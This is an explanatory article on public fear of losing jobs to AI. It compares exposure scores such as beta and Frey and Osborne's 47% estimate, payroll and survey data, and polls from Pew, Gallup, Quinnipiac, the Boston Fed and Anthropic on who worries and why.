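# Fear of losing jobs to AI: how it spreads on social media and what labour data show

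## What it means for AI to take a job

Fear of losing jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that software able to write, program and answer questions will leave fewer people in paid work. The worry is older than current chatbots but has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a June 2026 poll by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next twenty years (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). But in the payroll records of millions of American workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*).

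Both figures can be right, because one is a forecast that runs to 2046 and the other is a count that stops in mid-2026. The comparison also mixes several meanings of "AI taking a job".

### Layoffs, missing vacancies, smaller pay packets

Displacement means that a job is lost, or never created, because AI does the work. Realised displacement is displacement that has already happened and could in principle be measured.

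A layoff is the clearest case of AI taking a job. For example, an insurer dismisses its claims processors and uses software to handle the claims. The date of the job loss is known, and the employer has often given a reason.

A vacancy the employer never posts leaves no such trace. Suppose the insurer loses five claims processors to retirement and replaces none. It has cut five jobs without dismissing anybody, and the people who would have got those jobs never find out. Statisticians can count only the vacancies that exist. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services, fields vulnerable to AI, led US openings in October 2026. That is some evidence against a general freeze on office jobs, but openings don't always lead to hires, and the hiring rate only held steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that AI can lead employers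 to advertise jobs they are less intent on filling.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that firms may change their hiring plans before they start using any AI tools. A bank might turn away a graduate because its managers expect software to do the work next year. On a strict reading this is not displacement, since no AI is doing the work, but the graduate still misses out on the job.

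Workers can also keep a job but lose some of their income from it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts anyone who did any paid work in the survey week as employed, so a person whose week shrinks from forty hours to five stays in the employment total. The evidence on pay conflicts. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse in their payroll records, where the number of people employed adjusted and base pay did not. Edlich and Slok's effect is also largest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest, which is odd for a technology that people associate with desk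 work, so something besides AI may explain part of it.

Finally, a job can change without disappearing. A bookkeeper who used to type invoices now checks the ones that software has typed. The work may be duller or harder, but the bookkeeper still has a job, and total employment does not change.

### Gross and net, leaving and hiring

Gross job loss is the number of jobs that disappear, and net job loss is that number minus the jobs created in the same period. If AI ends 50,000 call-centre jobs in a month when hospitals and builders add 50,000, the gross loss is 50,000 and the net loss is zero, although the call-centre workers have still lost their jobs. AI can also create jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, credits heavy investment in AI with helping US manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, a month in which total employment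 fell by 6,000. Entirely new occupations can add jobs too. According to a research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, they contributed to employment growth in earlier waves of technology, particularly where the technology helped workers more than it replaced them.

A small net change in jobs can result from much larger numbers of hires and separations. US employers made 5.4 million hires in October 2026, against 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Separations are workers leaving jobs for any reason, including quits and layoffs. The net gain was about 200,000 jobs, roughly 4% of either total.

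Employment can therefore fall through layoffs or through reduced hiring. If 15 of a firm's 100 staff leave in an ordinary year and it hires only five replacements, it ends the year with 90 people without laying anyone off. Anyone looking for AI's effects in layoff news would miss this decline, which may be the more typical kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the weak employment of the youngest workers in AI-exposed occupations mainly to reduced hiring.

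### Tasks, occupations and the exposure score

Most claims about which jobs are "at risk" rest on a measure of exposure, which is based on the tasks that make up each occupation. O*NET, a US database, breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For example, acute care nurses set up mechanical ventilators, and online merchants e-mail customers to confirm their transactions. Software can plausibly send the e-mails but not set up the ventilators.

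Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The common score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by researchers at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 separately sorted tasks into three grades:

- A task has direct exposure if a person with access to a chatbot alone could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. "Same quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.
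- A task has exposure through added software if the chatbot alone would not save that much time, but a program that somebody could build on top of it would.
- Every other task has no exposure.

The score, which they call beta, is then

β = (share of tasks with direct exposure) + 0.5 × (share with exposure through added software)

The software tasks count for half because a firm must first build or buy the extra tools. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. AI can speed up three directly and four with added software, but not the other three. Then β = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues also give a lower bound that ignores the software tasks (here 0.3) and an upper bound that counts them in full (here 0.7). The score depends on weighting too, because they usually give "core" tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones. If five of the ten tasks are core, including all three direct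 ones and two of the four software ones, the same occupation scores 0.6.

Beta is a discounted share of a job's tasks, so a beta of 50% does not mean a 50% chance of losing the job. It has no time frame, and Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no prediction about when firms will adopt the technology. Their definition of exposure also does not separate cases where AI helps a worker from those where it replaces one.

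If each of the ten tasks in the example takes four hours of a forty-hour week, and AI halves the time for all seven exposed tasks, the worker saves 14 hours and has 26 hours of work left. This assumes that the firm has bought all the software. A team of ten now needs 260 hours instead of 400. If customers want exactly as much as before, six or seven people can do the work of ten, and three or four jobs are lost. If the lower cost brings in about 54% more orders, all ten stay busy, and if orders grow more than that, the firm has to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the general point that higher productivity can lower or raise employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand for its output responds.

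The score can overstate or understate exposure. The human raters knew AI well but knew most of the occupations less well. The method also takes little account of how important each task is to the job, so barbers received an implausible, reasonably high exposure score. The rubric was based on the models that the public could use in early 2023, and the models of late 2026 may easily do tasks that those could not. Some researchers now prefer observed exposure, which counts a task only where usage records show people applying AI to it at work. The two rankings do not always match. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations score high on exposure and low on current use.

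### Doing the task or helping with it

Two people in the same occupation can use the same chatbot differently. One pastes in a customer's complaint and sends whatever reply comes back. This is automating use, where AI does the task in the worker's place. The other drafts the reply and asks the chatbot what the draft is missing, which is complementary use, where AI helps the worker do the task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this distinction from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic sorts requests to its model Claude into these two groups. Beta doesn't distinguish between the two uses, because it records only that the task could go faster.

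Whether AI automates a worker's tasks or complements their work does not settle whether jobs are lost. A worker who hands over one dull task in ten may do more of the other nine, while an experienced lawyer who works faster with AI may no longer need a junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which AI replaces the textbook knowledge that new entrants bring and adds to the value of what older staff have learned from experience.

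### Whose job, and when

Perceived risk is how likely a person thinks it is that AI will take their own job, or other people's jobs, and the two can differ. A plumber may expect office work to shrink but feel secure in their own job. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked all adults, whether or not they had a job, if AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. This question is about net loss across the whole country. Somebody who expects mass layoffs and an equal number of new jobs ought to answer "not much difference". Somebody who expects a very slight decline by 2046 ought to answer "fewer", as ought somebody who expects a collapse.

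Pollsters can ask about AI's effect on society separately from its effect on the respondent. The Pew Research Center did so in a February 2026 survey, *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative*, but it asked about AI's effects overall, not about jobs.

The time horizon matters at least as much. A worker who expects to lose a job within a year has reason to save money or look for another post now, and it will be clear within a year whether the worker was right. A belief about the next two decades is a much less definite guide to what to do, and no employment report from 2026 can show whether it is correct.

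### Three kinds of data

Interviewers for the main American household survey contact about 60,000 eligible households a month. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, people are unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it, and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them need not have looked. Someone who gives up looking drops out of the unemployment rate. This happened on some scale in November 2026, when, as Rainey reports, the rate fell to 4.0% while the workforce shrank by about 178,000. When Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, added people who say they want a job but do not meet the official definition, the unemployment rate of recent graduates rose by nearly two percentage points.

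A household survey is useful because it covers everyone, including the self-employed, and records age and education. But its sample is so small that a monthly change in employment must be about 600,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*.

Each month the bureau collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The records count jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, and most self-employed people do not appear at all. If a freelance illustrator loses every client to an image generator, the count does not change. The margin of error on the monthly change is about 122,000 jobs either way, so November's loss of 6,000 could easily have been a gain.

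Private payroll companies hold more detailed records. The 4% figure at the start of this section comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers. The records include ages and job titles, so they can study groups such as software developers in their early twenties. The sample covers only full-time workers at firms that ADP served throughout the period, few of which have under ten employees. Firms that survive tend to grow faster, and employment in the sample has grown faster than in national statistics, so the 4% figure probably makes employment across the whole economy look stronger than it is.

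Layoff announcements are the third kind, and the one that spreads most easily as news. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tallies the cuts that US employers make public. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives a total of 75,321 for November 2026. These are planned cuts, and some are years away. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also give the reasons for the cuts themselves, and they attributed 28% of those in November to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Brookings warns that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

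Taken at face value, that 28% comes to about 21,000 jobs, or roughly 0.4% of the separations that American employers recorded in October. The 21,000 jobs are also about a sixth of the margin of error on the monthly payroll count, so the loss would have been too small to detect in the official employment total even if all of them had gone in a single month.

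## How many people are worried, and who they are

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 53% worried that it could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 6% of workers thought it would replace their own job. Three polls produced these figures within four weeks. The results are compatible because the pollsters asked about different people's jobs over different periods and counted different answers.

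### Jobs in the country as a whole

The 71% comes from a Pew Research Center poll of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, which has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. When Pew asked the same 20-year question in August 2024, 64% expected fewer jobs. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times, while the share expecting little change fell from 14% to 10% and the undecided share fell from 16% to 14%.

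The increase is steeper in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. Interviewers asked whether advances in AI were likely to decrease or increase "the number of job opportunities for people", or would not make much difference. Seventy percent answered "decrease", up from 56% in April 2025. The question has no time limit, and "opportunities" is looser than "jobs", so someone who expects a longer search for work could reasonably answer "decrease" even if total employment held steady. But the two polls used different wording and methods and their results were only a point apart, so the figure of about 70% is unlikely to be due to the wording or method of either one.

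A third poll also produced 71%, but on a different question. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a poll for Reuters of 4,446 adults between 13 and 18 August 2025, in which 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. The matching numbers are a coincidence, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, and "permanently" describes a much worse outcome than Pew's "fewer jobs".

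The share is lower in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Of the 1,320 adults who answered between 16 June and 19 July 2026, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment and jobs over the next ten years, 12% expected a positive effect, and 23% expected equal good and bad effects.

### One's own job and household

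Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. Gallup asks employed Americans how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their current job within five years. In early 2026, 18% said this was very or somewhat likely, up from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The recruitment firm 4 Corner Resources gives the sample as 23,717 employed adults, so the three-point rise is probably not due to chance. The question covers more than AI, so a warehouse worker who expects to be replaced by a robot also counts. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, a Gallup analysis of four survey waves between 2023 and early 2026, reports that only 3% to 4% of workers answered "very likely" in most waves. Among workers who had been laid off, only 1% told Gallup that AI or automation was the main cause.

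The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports a lower figure. The bank's economists added questions to a national survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. They counted respondents as worried if they rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The share who were worried rose from 5% to just over 10%. A broader measure rose from about 11% to 18%. It also includes workers who feared lower pay, and those who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt to AI even with training.

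In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of the 800 employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Reuters, 2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, completed on 8 June, in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work and 37% did not worry at all.

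In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), run from 11 to 16 June for an economic advocacy group, 1,309 employed respondents chose among five descriptions of what AI would do to their own job. Six percent chose "AI will replace my job", 34% expected it to improve the job, 24% expected it to make the job harder or less satisfying without replacing it, and 34% expected no effect. On a separate question about workplaces across the US economy, 67% of all respondents thought AI would make workers' experience worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) wrongly applied the 67% to people's own jobs in its headline. The correct figure was 30%, the 6% plus the 24%.

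### Why the figures run from 6% to 71%

The table puts the American results in order of size.

| Poll | Whose job | Period | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Anyone's in the US | 20 years | Expects fewer jobs | 71% |
| Ipsos, August 2025 | Anyone's | None given | Concerned about permanent job loss | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Anyone's | None given | Expects fewer opportunities | 70% |
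| Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, December 2025 | Own industry's | None given | Expects layoffs or fewer workers | 60% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Anyone's in the US | 10 years | Expects a negative effect | 58% |
| Reuters, June 2026 | Own household's | None given | Worried | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Own | None given | Very or somewhat concerned | 30% |
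| Gallup, early 2026 | Own | 5 years | Very or somewhat likely | 18% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, December 2025 | Own | None given | Worried (4 or 5 out of 5) | 10% |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | Own | None given | "AI will replace my job" | 6% |

Most of the variation between polls depends on whose job the pollster asked about. Many more people can worry about jobs nationally than about their own without contradiction. If AI removed one job in ten by 2046, everyone who told Pew "fewer jobs" would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs.

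Some of the gap may still be wishful thinking. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggests that people find it easier to forecast a hard job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves. The Boston Fed's breakdown by industry fits that reading. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 65% of workers expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their industry, and 3% worried about their own job. But one modest round of layoffs somewhere in the industry would prove the 65% right, so even this gap doesn't show that workers are engaging in wishful thinking.

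Simple arithmetic shows how much asking about a whole household could raise the share who report worry. Suppose one worker in ten is worried, and one worker's worry has no bearing on another's. The chance that neither partner in a two-worker household is worried is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 19% of these households contain a worried member. With three workers it is 27%. If worried people always lived with other worried people, the share would stay at 10%, so the true effect probably lies in between. Starting from Quinnipiac's 30%, the figure for two workers is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, close to the 53% in the Reuters poll. The match is partly luck, because many households have one worker or none, and each respondent in the Reuters poll reported only their own worry, not everyone's. Even so, the switch from "me" to "my household" could account for most of the gap between 30% and 53%.

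The time period a question covers also matters. A worker who put the risk of losing their job to AI at 4% each year would put it at 18% over five years, 34% over ten and 56% over twenty. That worker could tell Gallup that losing their job to AI was unlikely and tell a pollster who asked about the next twenty years that it was likely, without changing their mind.

Expecting job losses is also different from worrying about them. A retired teacher may expect fewer jobs without being worried, while a father with a mortgage may be very worried about a one-in-twenty risk. Poll results also depend on how much worry the pollster counts. If Quinnipiac had counted only people who were "very concerned", its figure would have been 10% instead of 30%, the same as the Boston Fed's.

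The share of people who are worried also depends on whether a survey counts those who aren't working. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that they could lose their job, or have their hours reduced, because of AI. The published figure of 29% worried is a share of all adults, 30% of whom said they were not working. Among those who were working, about 41% were worried. That is well above Quinnipiac's 30%, perhaps because Annenberg's question also covered shorter hours.

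A change of wording can even produce an apparent trend. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries, collected by the regional survey Latinobarómetro in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. Fear peaked in 2018, when about 84% agreed or strongly agreed, but Latinobarómetro changed the question each time. In 2017 it asked whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created, in 2018 whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and in 2020 and 2023 about the respondent's own job within ten years. Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four versions as equivalent in their models, but accept that including family members may have inflated the 2018 figure. Nobody chose "strongly disagree" that year, which is odd for a survey of this size and makes the peak harder to trust.

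The evidence on American trends is stronger because Pew, Quinnipiac, Gallup and the Boston Fed each compared two of their own results. All four found that worry had increased.

### Young people, Democrats and women

Young adults used to be less pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than the middle-aged. In 2024, 61% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 69% of those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park report that by June 2026 the share among under-30s had reached 73%, level with other adults under 65 and ten points above those aged 65 and over. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose even faster, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while for people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%.

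Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) was the most pessimistic generation in Quinnipiac's poll, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But among employed respondents, only 26% of Gen Z were concerned about their own job, compared with 34% of millennials and 35% of boomers. The groups are small, so these figures are imprecise, but Annenberg found a similar pattern. Among people who were working, about a third of adults under 30 were worried about their job or hours, compared with nearly half of those aged 30 to 49.

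One explanation is that young people mainly fear not getting a good job. Questions about "your job" miss that fear because they cover only the job the respondent already has. A 23-year-old waiting tables may be quite sure that AI won't replace waiters but worried that it will take the junior analyst job she hopes to get. If this is right, polls about people's own jobs understate worry in the group that weaker hiring would harm most.

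Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs nationally. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected fewer job opportunities. The gap in the Reuters household poll was similar, at 61% against 47%. It is less clear whether the divide extends to people's own jobs. Among employed people in Quinnipiac's poll, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. But in Annenberg's survey, about 48% of working Democrats were worried about their job or hours, compared with 31% of working Republicans.

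The evidence on gender is also mixed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 39% of employed women were concerned about their own job, compared with 23% of men, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. But Reuters reported that men and women had fairly similar levels of worry about their household. That could be because many of them live together, and a man whose wife does clerical work has reason to worry about her job even if he feels secure in his own.

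### Britain, Denmark, India and elsewhere

In a 2026 survey, British and American workers thought AI was worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India thought it was worse for themselves than for society. The survey, reported in *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), covered 8,234 working-age adults in the four countries in June and July. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research.

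The British were pessimistic about the economy in general, and only 14% expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. Danish workers were the least afraid of AI replacing their own job. Denmark's welfare system may be one reason, since employers can dismiss people fairly easily but the state provides generous income support and help with finding new work. However, Danes were also the most satisfied with their jobs, and four countries are too few to test the explanation.

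In India, 27% of respondents named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their career over the next decade. Because the survey ran online, 77% of respondents there had a university degree and 84% did white-collar work, so the sample represents the country's workforce poorly. The result better describes educated, urban Indians, many of them in an economy that depends on selling software and office services to foreign companies.

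The largest international survey, run by the payroll company ADP in late summer 2025, covered more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries. Only 22% strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination (Hayes and Northup 2026, *Job insecurity*). The main question wasn't about AI, though the survey is often cited as evidence about it. *Workers around the world are scared* (Lichtenberg 2026), an article in Fortune, blames AI for the result. A worker who feared a recession, a bad boss or a factory closure would have given the same answer. The share had also barely changed since 2024, while several polls specifically about AI recorded rising worry.

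The 22% counts only people who strongly agreed that their job was safe, so the other 78% are not necessarily afraid. People in different countries may also differ in how readily they "strongly agree" with anything, which may help explain why the ranking of countries doesn't seem to match actual job security. Nigeria came first with 38% and the United States had 28%, while Japan, known for lifetime employment, came last with 5%. India's 30% was the highest in the Asia-Pacific region, according to ADP's *India Leads APAC in Job Security Confidence* (2026), and the British figure was about a quarter, according to ADP's *Only one in four UK workers feel confident their job is safe*.

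### Does worry follow exposure?

If workers judge their risk by what AI can do in their own line of work, worry should be highest in the most exposed occupations. The most direct test is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). In December 2025, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users open-ended questions. From the answers, Claude inferred each person's occupation where it could and recorded whether the person described AI as already replacing their role or likely to do so soon. Anthropic compared these responses with each occupation's observed exposure to AI, which it measured only from Claude usage.

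For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the share of people who perceived a threat to their job was 1.3 points higher. At that rate, the share would be about 6.5 points higher in an occupation with 60% exposure than in one with 10%. That increase is fairly small, but because few people mentioned a threat at all, those in the most exposed quarter mentioned one three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Early-career users were also much more worried than senior ones.

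The sample is limited to people who had a personal Claude account and chose to take part. It leaves out people who avoid AI because they fear it, people whose work gives them no use for it, and people who use only a company account or a rival product. The exposure measure also comes from Claude, so an occupation that relies on other AI tools will look less exposed than it is. Anthropic did not ask everyone directly whether they feared for their job, so a worried person who talked about something else counts as not worried. A software engineer may be more likely than a teacher to raise the subject with a chatbot, which could create part of the slope even if both were equally worried.

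Anthropic did ask directly in its next survey, launched in April 2026. It linked about 9,700 respondents to records of how they used Claude between mid-May and early June. Ten percent thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs in a normal year. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason for their forecast, or about 4% of the whole sample. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within the year above 60%.

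The survey also found that people who devoted a larger share of their use to handing whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding new work than those who used it as a helper. This may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more. Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude, and the result hardly changed, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. The sample was also unrepresentative of workers as a whole. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and only 12% were women.

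Gallup's data support general claims better because its samples represent American workers as a whole. Makridis found that people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Workers in occupations that score high on the measure by Eloundou and colleagues were also more fearful, and the gap between them and other workers began to widen in early 2026. Makridis suggests that people who watch AI do parts of their work every day start to wonder whether they are needed, a question that doesn't arise for those who seldom use it.

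Annenberg's figures show no sign of such a doubling. Among people who were working, about 42% of heavy AI users were worried about their job or hours, compared with 39% of light users and 46% of those who had not used AI in the past month. The last group is small, perhaps 110 people, so its figure could easily be off by ten points.

Workers' fear of losing their jobs may depend more on how well AI works for them than on how often they use it. The Boston Fed's economists compared workers with similar jobs, incomes and backgrounds who had some contact with AI. An estimated 6.4% of those who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive worried about losing their job, compared with 6.1% of those who strongly agreed and 21.2% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed. The economists think the first group does work that AI can't easily do, the second has used AI to become more valuable,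 and the third has handed over some tasks to AI without getting much in return. The pattern was nearly the opposite in Anthropic's interviews, where people whom AI had slowed down and people whom it had sped up the most were both more worried than those in between. Both patterns are uncertain, because Anthropic interviewed only Claude users who volunteered and only 6% of the Boston Fed's sample strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive.

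Comparisons between broad types of work give some support to the idea that workers more exposed to AI worry more. In Jacobs' four countries, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, against 29% of manual and service workers. Jacobs calls this a striking match with exposure research. Part of the difference may come from India, where respondents were unusually worried about automation. If each country supplied a similar number of workers, Indians made up nearly three in ten of the white-collar group but only about one in seven of the manual and service group. Quinnipiac's American figures avoid this problem and show a similar gap, with 32% of white-collar and 22% of blue-collar workers concerned about their own job. In the Boston Fed's survey, no one with a doctorate or professional degree was worried in 2024. A year later 14%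 of doctorate holders were, more than in any other educational group, but the survey covered only 1,300 households and so included few people with doctorates.

Other results show the opposite. In Latin America, Cremaschi and colleagues found that fear was strongest among the least educated. In ADP's survey, 30% of knowledge workers strongly agreed that their jobs were safe, against 16% of people who do repetitive tasks. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed people both with and without a four-year degree had at least some concern, but 12% of those without a degree were very concerned, against 7% of graduates. In households earning under $50,000, 14% were very concerned, against 6% in those earning over $200,000. Reuters, however, found little difference by education in how much people worried about their household.

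The wording of the questions accounts for some of this conflict. ADP asked about job security in general, which has always been worse in low-paid work. The Latin American questions were mostly about robots, which threaten factory and warehouse workers more than accountants. Gallup and Jacobs asked how likely a job loss was, whereas Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were. Concern also depends on how badly the loss would hurt them. A lawyer with savings and a cleaner with none might both put their risk at 5%, but the cleaner would have more reason to be "very concerned". This would explain why exposed, well-paid workers more often see AI as a threat to their jobs while poorer workers more often feel strongly about it, although no poll here asked the same people both how likely a job loss was and how badly it would hurt them.

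Exposure also leaves much of the variation between individuals unexplained. Makridis found that workers who strongly agreed that their employer cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were six to seven points less likely to fear losing their job to AI. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users and also appeared when Gallup followed the same people over time.

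## How forecasts and exposure scores become claims about lost jobs

A claim about lost jobs often starts as a score for tasks, and people tend to drop a qualification each time they repeat it. The beta score measures how much of a job AI could speed up. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports a beta score of 0.53 for American paralegals and 0.48 for general paediatricians. To turn scores into a number of workers, researchers have to choose a cutoff, and the paper uses 0.5. Every paralegal in the country then counts as exposed and no general paediatrician does, although their scores differ by only 0.05.

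A journalist who changes "exposed workers" to "jobs at risk" implies a probability that nobody has estimated. "Jobs lost" also implies that employers will buy the software and cut staff instead of taking on more work, and that they will do so by some date. *The White-Collar Hit List*, published by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, has a headline about jobs "most likely to be phased out" within five years. The sentence beneath it goes from roles that are "most vulnerable" to "the resulting job losses".

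Some reports don't use exposure scores. A researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) recalled that many news articles had claimed AI was disrupting entry-level work, based on interviews and speculative readings of broad labour data, when the evidence about young workers was weak at best.

### The 47%

The best-known number of this kind comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013, published in a journal in 2017), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation.

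Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the job descriptions and gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model to these labels, using nine O*NET ratings of things that computers did badly, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a score f, which they converted into a probability:

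P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne put every occupation with a probability above 0.7 in the high-risk group and added up the people working in those occupations. They therefore counted everyone in an occupation at 0.71 and no one in an occupation at 0.69.

When they trained the model on half of the labels, it predicted the other half well. That shows the labels were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, object that the group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their tasks include interviewing a client's staff and interpreting its performance. When Coelli and Borland raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of jobs at high risk fell from 64% to 31%.

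Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. But the same paper describes occupations with a high probability of automation as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and suggests a period of perhaps a decade or two, so a reader could reasonably take it as a forecast.

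The New Statesman called the result a "startling prediction" and listed Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, the Bank of England and the author Yuval Noah Harari among those who took up the work. In Australia, according to The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be*, the main predictions of job losses came directly from this one study and prompted calls for a universal basic income. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* advised policymakers to be cautious with such figures, but still described them as suggesting that the number of jobs would fall by 9% to 47%, although no study had estimated a fall in the number of jobs.

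The 9% comes from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They argued that occupations Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They therefore based their estimate on the tasks individual workers reported doing, and found that 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable. LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* calls the study "predictably underreported". But the lower estimate isn't necessarily better. Coelli and Borland think most of the gap from Frey and Osborne's estimate arises because the survey data have only 39 broad occupation groups, which blurs real differences between occupations.

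Employment data offer a partial test. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, against 10.9% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all occupations, a higher probability of automation did predict slower growth, but not once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether a job was routine, which economists already knew mattered. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that the number of insurance underwriters, whom Frey and Osborne had put at the top of their risk list, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021.

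Neither comparison refutes what Frey and Osborne wrote, because the two decades they considered run to 2033 and an occupation can grow while machines take over parts of it. ITIF also mocks them for including fashion models, a criticism that seemed stronger in 2022 than it does now. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) cite the spread of computer-generated models in their favour.

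In that reappraisal they described the 47% as jobs "exposed" to new technology, a milder phrase than "at risk". They conceded that AI had reached creative and social work they had thought safe, including writing and programming. They expected generative AI to increase competition within occupations but not to cause widespread displacement. They compared it to Uber, whose arrival cut drivers' hourly earnings by 10% without reducing the number of drivers. They based this forecast partly on a wrong guess that language models were already close to their limits. Mouchel and colleagues note that by 2026 AI systems could use browsers and software tools to do multi-step work.

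Frey and Osborne also argue, against most of their critics, that task scores can miss jobs that disappear when somebody reorganises the work. Counting the tasks a machine can do would have suggested that lamplighters were safe, since no robot could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. But electric lights controlled from a substation removed the need to climb.

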